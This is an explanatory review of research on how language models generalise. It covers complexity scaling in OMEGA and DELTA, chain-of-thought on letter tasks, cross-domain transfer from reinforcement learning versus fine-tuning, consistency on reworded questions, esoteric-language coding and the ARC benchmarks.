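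On problems about distributing letters among containers, giving the models up to 32 attempts raised their chance of at least one success to nearly 100% at low complexity. At level 6 the chance was still zero, although a standard algorithm would have to track only 36 states in the example that Sun and colleagues give.

They suggest that this reflects fundamental limits of transformers. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that these four models became unreliable at some level of complexity. Later models may fail only at higher levels. Since nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, nobody can say at which level the problems became out-of-distribution for them.

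### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

The second experiment controls the last stage of training. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. They then tested it on fresh problems of the same kind and on problems that were new in the way that setting was meant to test. The table combines figures from the blog post and the conference version of *OMEGA*.

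| Setting | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, average | Up 38 points | Up 19 points |
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | From 30% to 91% | To 83% |
| Exploratory, geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Compositional | Polygon rotation from 13% to 69%; pattern matching from 6% to 16% | Usually up by less than 6 points |
| Transformative, matrix rank | Up 56 points | From 70% to about 40% |
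| Transformative, other settings | Substantial gains | Mostly near 0%; best gain 10 points |

On the exploratory tests, about half of the average gain carried over to harder problems. The model trained on levels 1 and 2, and the gains were mainly at level 3, just above the levels used in training. On greatest common divisor problems, this training raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%. Extending the training to levels 1 to 4 did not improve accuracy at level 5 either.

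The compositional results are harder to interpret. Training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots produced no gain on problems that needed both. The polygon and pattern-matching skills that OMEGA combines in the rectangle problem are a poor test of composition, because the model still got only 16% on pattern matching alone and can't be expected to combine a skill it hasn't learned. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems. When Sun and colleagues replaced one or both skills with a similar one, these gains shrank sharply or disappeared, so the model seems to combine skills only when they are closely related.

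The one notable gain on the transformative tests was 10 points. The model achieved it with the familiar method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems, rather than with a new one.

Before this training, the model already solved 70% of the matrix rank problems that were supposed to need a new method, so its pretraining data probably included a suitable method. Rewarding the familiar method then made the model worse at these problems.

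Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, showed the same patterns. Both models are small, though, and 1,000 problems is little training. The transformative test is also hard for reinforcement learning, because training rewarded only a method that the model then had to abandon.

### Can reinforcement learning teach a new method?

Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if a model never succeeds, so some researchers argue that it only makes existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when each had one attempt, but the originals matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

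*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of OMEGA's seven authors, tests this argument with a follow-up benchmark called DELTA. DELTA uses programming problems, where the answer is itself a program, instead of mathematics. This is partly because a model that can run Python can get many of OMEGA's answers, such as the rank of a matrix, without doing the reasoning itself.

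For their main test, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. Programs have only two main kinds of component. One removes a colour from the front of a robot's tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

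Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only programs that pass every test case, got nowhere. The researchers then tried a training scheme with two stages:

1. They gave partial credit. A program that passed 14 of 20 test cases, for example, would earn a reward of 0.7. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.
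2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

A sudden jump after a long period of little visible progress is called grokking. A researcher who had stopped training after 400 steps of the second stage would have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn the task.

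This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a skill it did not usefully have before, but it does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles helped only if they were similar in structure. Training first on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training first on a number-comparison family of equal difficulty did not.

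But learning HAS is not transformative generalisation, because the model trained with feedback on 742 HAS puzzles, and the 100 test puzzles were of the same kind.

DELTA tests generalisation on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems, each involving one skill, such as handling a rotating box or gravity. It solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems. On harder versions, graded easy, medium and hard, it solved 50% to 75%, 15% to 50% and below 10% respectively. As in OMEGA, training on simple problems helped with somewhat harder ones, but the benefit disappeared as difficulty increased.

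Results on new combinations of skills were much better than in OMEGA. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge two pieces of code, while a combined mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning. If they are right, a model's score for compositional generalisation in one subject is weak evidence of how well it will combine skills in another.

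The transformative tests used special starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever, and accuracy stayed near zero. These problems may not need a new method, because a correct simulation should handle a repeating path like any other. The failures could come partly from small numerical errors that build up over time.

### Written reasoning outside the training data

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined whether these steps still work when a problem differs from the training data. They trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters.

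The main experiments use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL followed by F1 and F2, the model should write the intermediate result, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. The researchers compared four grades of novelty and counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

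| Grade | Example of training data | Example of test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| New composition | F1 then F1; F1 then F2; F2 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0.01% |
| Partly out-of-distribution | F1 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| Fully out-of-distribution | F1 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0% |

For the last two rows, F2 never appears in the training data, so the model has no way to learn what it means, and these results are not evidence of poor reasoning. The new compositions are a fairer test because the model was trained on both operations.

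The errors suggest that the models copied whole sequences from training. A model trained on every pair except F1 then F1 always got the first step of that pair right but almost never got the final answer, because it continued as if the second operation were F2. A model trained only on F1 then F2 always gave the right answer to F2 then F1, but with the wrong intermediate step. Copying the training sequence was enough because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers used an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, a model trained on one order got nothing right on the other.

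These results seem to conflict with those of Pruthi and colleagues, whose small transformers were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length when they wrote out each step. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. Pruthi and colleagues trained on longer sequences of several operations, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models saw at most three pairs, which are easy to memorise as units. Zhao and colleagues' models also quickly learned a previously unseen sequence when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples showed it.

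Changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters got 0% on strings of two, three, five and six. Shorter strings are no harder, so difficulty cannot be the reason. The models added or dropped letters to match the length used in training, much as some SCAN networks ended long outputs too early. Performance improved when the researchers grouped the training text to expose the model to a range of lengths, which suggests that part of the failure came from training on a single length.

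Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that reasoning depends on how close the test is to the training data:

test error ≤ training error + 2 × B × distance + a small sampling term

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and the distance between the training and test distributions runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If each answer is simply right or wrong, B is 1. For a length that never occurs in training, the distance is also 1, so the formula limits the error rate to at most about 200%, which every model meets, including one that handles the new length perfectly. The formula guarantees good performance on problems very similar to the training problems, but it does not predict failure on different ones.

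### Do the small models represent large ones?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to drawing broad conclusions from this study. He points out that the model had only about 600,000 parameters, and argues that reasoning emerges only in much larger models. He also says that applying F1 and F2 in order is computation, not reasoning, because there is no choice to make. Real reasoning models try an approach and, if it is failing, switch to another, often with a word such as "wait". He notes that the study did not compare the model with people, and that people also reason badly outside their own field.

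The May 2026 version of the study partly addresses the point about model size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and saw the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter tasks. Both scored 100% on problems like those in training, but on new compositions Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, Llama scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%.

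So the failure also occurs in larger models, but this does not show how a large model reasons in ordinary use. Narrow fine-tuning can teach a model to reproduce one template, as OMEGA's matrix problems suggest. The labels F1 and F2 also have no meaning for a pretrained model. A better test would skip fine-tuning, describe the operations in plain English, and ask for a combination or length unlikely to occur in any text.

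Goedecke's point about computation also limits the conclusion, because the letter tasks test whether a model can follow a procedure, not whether it can choose one. His point about people is weaker here. Someone who had learned what F1 and F2 do could probably apply F1 twice easily, though the study did not test this.

### What saturated mathematics benchmarks leave open

Scores are much higher on some standard mathematics benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for several open models with about 32 billion parameters on MATH (a set of competition problems), the 2025 AIME and OMEGA.

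| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | OMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 96.2 | 78.1 | 53.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think, after supervised fine-tuning only | 95.6 | 66.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 3 VL Thinking | 96.7 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 95.4 | 70.9 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92.6 | 56.3 | 38.9 |

MATH is close to saturated, with only about 4 points between the best and worst models. On OMEGA, the same models are more than 14 points apart. Training after supervised fine-tuning raised Olmo's MATH score by 0.6 points and its OMEGA score by 10.3, so someone looking only at MATH would have missed most of the improvement.

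The gap between 96 and 53 does not measure generalisation, because OMEGA's problems may simply be harder and the 53.4 is a single score that does not separate the three kinds of generalisation. The models also rank in almost the same order on OMEGA as on AIME, which fits the view that capability can be captured by one general measure, but this comparison covers only five rows.

A saturated benchmark shows that models can solve problems up to the complexity it contains, but not how they do on harder ones, or whether they learned from easier problems or equally hard ones. To measure exploratory generalisation, a tester has to give models increasingly complex problems, like OMEGA's, until accuracy falls.

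High scores are stronger evidence that models can combine skills. Competition problems often need several techniques at once, so a model that solves almost all of them can clearly use techniques together. It is less clear whether the model can combine two techniques it has never seen together, since many combinations appear in published solutions. DELTA's results with bouncing balls show that a small model can sometimes manage new combinations after training on the separate skills.

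Transformative generalisation is the hardest to infer from a benchmark score. A model may solve a problem using a clever method it has already read about, or avoid needing one by working through thousands of cases. In the word-counting problem, for instance, a model can reach the right answer for n = 5, which is 240, by going through the cases, but for n = 500 it would need the clever method. Even then, a correct answer would show only that the model can find the method. To call the method new, a tester would have to know that it was missing from the model's training.

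## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

A developer who trains a model on mathematics would like it to improve at coding and law too. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025) looked for such cross-domain transfer in two studies. In one they compared existing models before and after reinforcement learning, and in the other they trained models themselves on one field at a time.

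For the comparison, the researchers searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and chose 18 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters whose developers had disclosed their reinforcement learning data. They ran each model, and the version it started from, on 16 benchmarks: four in maths, seven in coding and five in "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. They counted a benchmark as in-domain if the model had trained on the benchmark's field.

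On average, training raised in-domain accuracy by 2.87 percentage points and lowered out-of-domain accuracy by 3.19 points. But in-domain changes ranged from −26 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models became less accurate in the domain they were trained on.

The two largest in-domain gains, of 30 and 25 points, are also suspect. Both came from training coding models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that before this training scored 0.5% and 5.0% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 67%. The larger models were probably not giving their answers in the format the test required, and training may have fixed only that. Without these two models, the average in-domain change is −0.2 points and the average out-of-domain change is −3.7. The comparison is weak evidence about whether gains transfer, because many of the models gained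 little in-domain.

### Training on one field at a time

The developers of those 18 models also used different data and methods. To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same way, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The table shows accuracy on six of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | After maths | After coding | After knowledge |
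|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2% | 68.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use software libraries) | 11.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.0% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

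None of the three models improved significantly on its two untrained fields combined. Maths training raised maths accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered combined accuracy in the other two fields by 1.8. It improved coding, so the fall came from the knowledge benchmarks, mainly FinBench. The other four knowledge benchmarks changed by less than 3 points each.

The researchers conclude that gains transfer between fields that need similar reasoning. They had one AI model solve problems from every benchmark and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning or checking. They then measured how much the mix of step types differed between fields. On a scale where 0 means no difference, maths and coding differed by 0.18, maths and knowledge by 0.29, and coding and knowledge by 0.69.

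The model trained on knowledge problems got worse at knowledge benchmarks, even though its average reward on the training problems rose by 71%. Similarity between fields does not explain this decline. "Knowledge" may be too broad to count as one field, since practice on questions from many subjects does not necessarily help with a particular finance test.

These effects are also small compared with the apparent noise. Two models in the study trained on the maths problems for one full pass, apparently in separate runs, and scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. The starting model matters too. When the researchers repeated the maths training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in maths and by 1.4 points elsewhere.

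### The Generalization Spectrum

A label such as "coding" is a poor guide to how close a test problem is to anything the model trained on. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, instead measured transfer distance for individual problems. They trained a model on 64 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website, and tested it on variants of each problem at five distances.

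| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0: exact recall | Nothing | A girl crosses a maze two rows deep, where cells switch between ground and lava. After each switch, can she still reach the exit? |
| D1: implementation | The programming language (C++ instead of Python) | The same maze problem |
| D2: context | The story, but not the inputs, outputs or solution | A trolley travels along two parallel railway lines, where segments close and reopen. Can it still reach the depot? |
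| D3: category | Everything except the broad type of algorithm | Find the fewest buses needed to get from one city to another |
| D4: unpaired | Everything (a problem picked at random from the same source) | Add a link to a network and decide whether it has a path of an exact length |

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories for D2. Gemini 3 Pro then solved each new problem without seeing the original, and its solution had to pass the original problem's tests.

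The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Longer training tends to raise scores on both the training problems and their variants, so a method might do better on D2 only because it had learned the original problems more thoroughly. To control for this, they saved copies of each model during training and compared only copies with about the same D0 score, an approach they call matched memorisation. Reinforcement learning reached a D0 score of about 0.7 after 220 training steps, and supervised fine-tuning reached it after 1,900.

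A score of 0.7 means that the model solves a problem in 70% of attempts, on average. The gain at each level is the score after training minus the score before it:

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Average gain, D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 | |
| Gain | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
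| Fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | |
| Gain | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

The average for reinforcement learning is (0.39 + 0.14 + 0.08 + 0.12) ÷ 4, or about 0.18. The average for fine-tuning is (0.20 + 0.00 − 0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 4, or 0.03. Both models did about equally well on the original problems, but almost none of the fine-tuned model's ability carried over when the story changed.

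Zhang and colleagues also divide each gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − score before training)

On D2, reinforcement learning gained 0.14 out of a possible 0.71, or about 20%. The near-far gap is the average normalised gain on D1 and D2 minus the average on D3 and D4. It was 21.9 points for reinforcement learning and 18.4 for fine-tuning. As with the generalisation gap, fine-tuning's smaller near-far gap does not mean that it did better.

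Reinforcement learning improved performance no more on D3 than on D4, so practice on one problem did not visibly help with others that use the same type of algorithm. The gains at both levels may come from a general improvement at competition programming.

### Why fine-tuning transferred less

The errors suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned how the solutions looked and how the problems were worded. During training, an average of 17.6% of its C++ programs on D1 failed to compile, probably because it was copying patterns from the Python solutions. The average was 5.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

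On D2, the main difference was the choice of algorithm. GPT-5.2 classified the failed attempts. On the original problems, 116 used an unsuitable algorithm before training, 62 after fine-tuning and 44 after reinforcement learning. When the problems were given new stories, the counts were 177, 172 and 125. The fine-tuned model often recognised which algorithm a problem needed, but mostly when the problem had its original wording.

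A worked example in the prompt helped the untrained model only when the example's solution also worked for the test problem. With the paired training problem and its solution in the prompt, the model scored 0.65 on D0, 0.57 on D1 and 0.63 on D2, where the solution worked for both problems. On D3 and D4, where it did not, the model scored 0.17 and 0.10, lower than with no example. A randomly chosen example lowered the score at every level.

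When the researchers showed a language model all 64 training problems, it picked the matching one every time for D0 to D2, so a user would not have to find those matches by hand. It never found the match for D3.

All these figures come from one 4-billion-parameter model in one field. With only 64 problems at each level, a score has a standard error of up to about 6 points, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. They repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the average gain at a D0 score of about 0.5 was 0.08 for reinforcement learning and 0.03 for fine-tuning. With 256 training problems, reinforcement learning still did better on D1 and D2, but the methods were about equal on D3 and D4. Its advantage is therefore less certain on distant problems than on close ones. Even D4 is competition programming, so the experiment does not test whether training on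 code helps with anything else.

### Fine-tuning on better data

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, which compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on artificial tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some of the evidence for this claim comes from short training runs, solutions of uneven quality and weak starting models.

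The Generalization Spectrum gives evidence that the source of the training solutions affects transfer. In another run, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions instead of reference solutions. At a D0 score of about 0.7, the model scored 0.40, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 on D1 to D4. Reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own attempts, did clearly better on D1 and D2 but scored almost the same on D3 and D4.

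The amount of data also matters. In a typical comparison, the model trained with reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each problem, while the fine-tuned model is trained on one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on about 15,000 solutions, one for each problem, did worse. Fine-tuning on 39,000 correct solutions came close to reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on 138,000 attempts was about equal to it, although about 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers.

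Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the fine-tuning data came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. This is a fair argument against the slogan, but reinforcement learning was still needed to train the model that produced most of the data.

Part of the measured transfer may also be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model scored 9.2% before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on one solution per problem from the larger model, it scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the fine-tuned model must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. Hou and colleagues therefore have good evidence that fine-tuning can match reinforcement learning on these tests, but weaker evidence that maths training improved reasoning in other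 fields by ten points.

### Larger models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tests in other fields one model improved while the other got worse. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. A result from one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same training will affect another.

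They also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every test outside maths. Qwen got worse on many but improved on some. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers think Qwen did better than Gemma because the solutions came from its own model family. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that, after training on maths alone, reinforcement learning harmed performance in other domains less than fine-tuning did, but brought only limited gains in them.

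Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by a change in which strategies a model chooses. In their simplified theory, reinforcement learning makes a model keep the strategies that its training favours and drop the rest. Among those it keeps, the proportions stay the same. On a new problem,

chance of a working strategy = share of kept strategies that work ÷ share of all kept strategies

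where both shares are the model's shares from before training. Suppose a model uses algebra in 50% of its attempts, exhaustive search in 30% and a diagram in 20%, and that training favours algebra and search equally. The model drops diagrams, so its use of search rises to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. It now does better on a new problem that only search can solve, but its chance on a problem that needs a diagram falls from 20% to zero. The same process could explain why training made OMEGA's model worse at some matrix problems.

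To check for this narrowing, the researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This fits the theory but does not prove that losing strategies caused the lower scores in other fields.

### From mathematics to conversation and back

Ordinary conversation is much further from maths than coding is. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 5,000 maths problems or 5,000 chat prompts. For the reward, they used either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response by predicting what people would prefer. They measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's.

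| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Transfer was much stronger from chat to maths than from maths to chat. Chat training improved MATH-500 scores 93% as much as maths training with checked answers did (7.6 points against 8.2), but maths training improved conversation only 45% as much as chat training did (25.6 points against 56.9). Changing the reward on the maths problems made little difference, so most of the remaining gap in conversation came from the lack of chat prompts.

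The gains on MATH-500 came mainly from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while only 1.8% of answers had been correct but badly formatted to begin with. The training probably made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it much new mathematics, since 1,000 unrelated prompts were enough for most of the gains in maths and coding.

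Some skills benefit more than others from training in a different field. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports experiments in which the same Qwen model was trained on one of four fields at a time. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points whichever field it trained on. Science scores improved somewhat after training on other fields, but logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on logic and puzzles.

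### Does breadth have to be bought field by field?

These results are evidence against the strictest version of the coverage argument, which holds that a model improves only at the skills it is trained on. A supporter could reply that the model had already trained on maths in pretraining. If so, developers can improve a range of skills with little extra training where pretraining covered them, but still need to train the model specifically on other skills. The results for logic puzzles and conversation fit this view, though nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of each was in Qwen's pretraining data.

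Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another, which the coverage argument does not predict. A developer who trains a model on one skill may have to retest its other skills and train it further to restore them.

The coverage argument also predicts that training on more fields will do little for a field that the developer leaves out. Hu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of maths, coding and knowledge problems, but none of the three fields was left out to test this prediction. Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing it by adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's maths training. The model improved at coding, but not consistently in other fields. This supports the coverage argument a little, but going from one field to two adds very little variety compared with the range of environments that frontier developers buy.

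## How models do on reworded questions and unfamiliar tasks

Maths and medicine are different fields, but a language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about both before anyone fine-tunes it on either. Other tests make smaller changes than switching fields, such as rewording a question or changing the objects in a picture. Some use a task that is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data in any form.

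### Easy questions in several versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models reliably answer questions that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout. The researchers ran 18 models several times on each prompt and measured three things. The table shows the results for the top five models.

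| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved in at least one of several attempts | 100% |
| Families solved consistently, across repeated attempts and variations | 80.5% to 92.4% |

The 92.4% score is from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal. Smaller, faster models were much less consistent. The worst of them solved nearly every family at least once, but only 18.6% consistently.

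A low consistency score can come from random errors as well as from sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model gets each answer right 97% of the time, however the question is worded, and its errors are independent. If it were tested on four wordings of each question, it would get all of them right for about 89% of questions. With sixteen wordings, that would fall to 61%. To measure sensitivity to wording, a tester would compare how often the model's answer changes between two wordings with how often it changes between two attempts at the same wording.

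The researchers' choice of questions also makes models look worse than a random set of easy ones would. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all available by June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Models outside that panel may have a small advantage, because the researchers didn't select questions based on those models' mistakes.

Most of the remaining errors seem to come from visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text and symbols. A company that wants to process written forms would learn more from the text results alone.

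Testers have used variants of test questions for several years. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) replaced a fixed set of school maths problems with many controlled variants, so that a model could not rely on having memorised particular questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that variants only partly solve this problem, because a model trained on 10,000 problems of one type may be able to complete the next one as a familiar pattern, even if its names and numbers are new.

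### Programming in obscure languages

A tester can avoid familiar patterns by choosing material that is rare everywhere. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match, in five languages that programmers invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions.

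All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. But in May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. AI developers also have little reason to buy training data for languages that nobody uses at work.

The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, GPT-5.4 got the best score, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. No model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

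The models failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs, but many of them did the wrong thing. In the three rarest languages, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and would not run. For example, programs in Whitespace often contained visible characters.

Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models struggled mainly because the languages were unfamiliar. But the languages are also designed to be hard to use. A person who knew all eight Brainfuck commands would still find it laborious to sort a list with them, so a comparison with Python doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of difficulty.

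A second study got different results within months. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. This time the models could edit files, run code without limit, keep their work from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

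Both studies tested GPT-5.4, so the improvement did not come from using a newer model. The table shows how its Brainfuck results varied with the conditions.

| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with the language's documentation | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with feedback from the interpreter | 5 |
| Full set of tools, but the model must write the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
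| Full set of tools, including programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The last step made the largest difference. The strongest models wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 submitted a 1,884-character program written directly in Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Nobody had suggested this strategy. It works because the Python program can keep track of details, such as which memory cell holds which number, that are easy to get wrong in Brainfuck itself.

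The models coped with the unfamiliar task by turning most of it into a familiar one. This is a real ability, and it would be useful to a company with its own in-house programming language. But it is weak evidence of transformative generalisation, because programs that write other programs are common and the models had probably trained on many of them.

Written advice to use the strategy did not help weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without advice to use a generator. When Sharma and colleagues gave it a small library of working code for building generators, it solved 64, so it seems to have been able to use these tools but not build them itself. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved only 7 even with the library, which it seems to have been unable to use.

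The study also bears on whether one general score is enough. The six models' scores differed by at most 6.6 points on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, but by up to 88.4 points on the obscure languages. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 76.8% on the software repairs to Haiku's 73.3%, but only 11.3% on the obscure languages to Haiku's 24.7%. Heavy training on ordinary software work would produce this pattern. Different harnesses might also produce it, because Kimi and Haiku each ran in a different one. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory.

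### The three ARC benchmarks

The languages in EsoLang-Bench are rare, but a model's training data may include text about them. The ARC benchmarks use even less familiar tasks, which their designers invented. The benchmarks are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs them.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every enclosed space with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but requires several rules at once, or rules that depend on what a symbol means within the puzzle. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2.

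ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win, then use what it has learned in later levels, which combine the game's rules in harder ways.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes several measures to keep the games new to models:

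- The foundation hired its own developers to invent the games and avoid any resemblance to existing ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go".
- Two games count as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together.
- Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning that the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

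These measures keep the hidden games different from one another and from the public ones, but a developer could still generate similar games for its own training.

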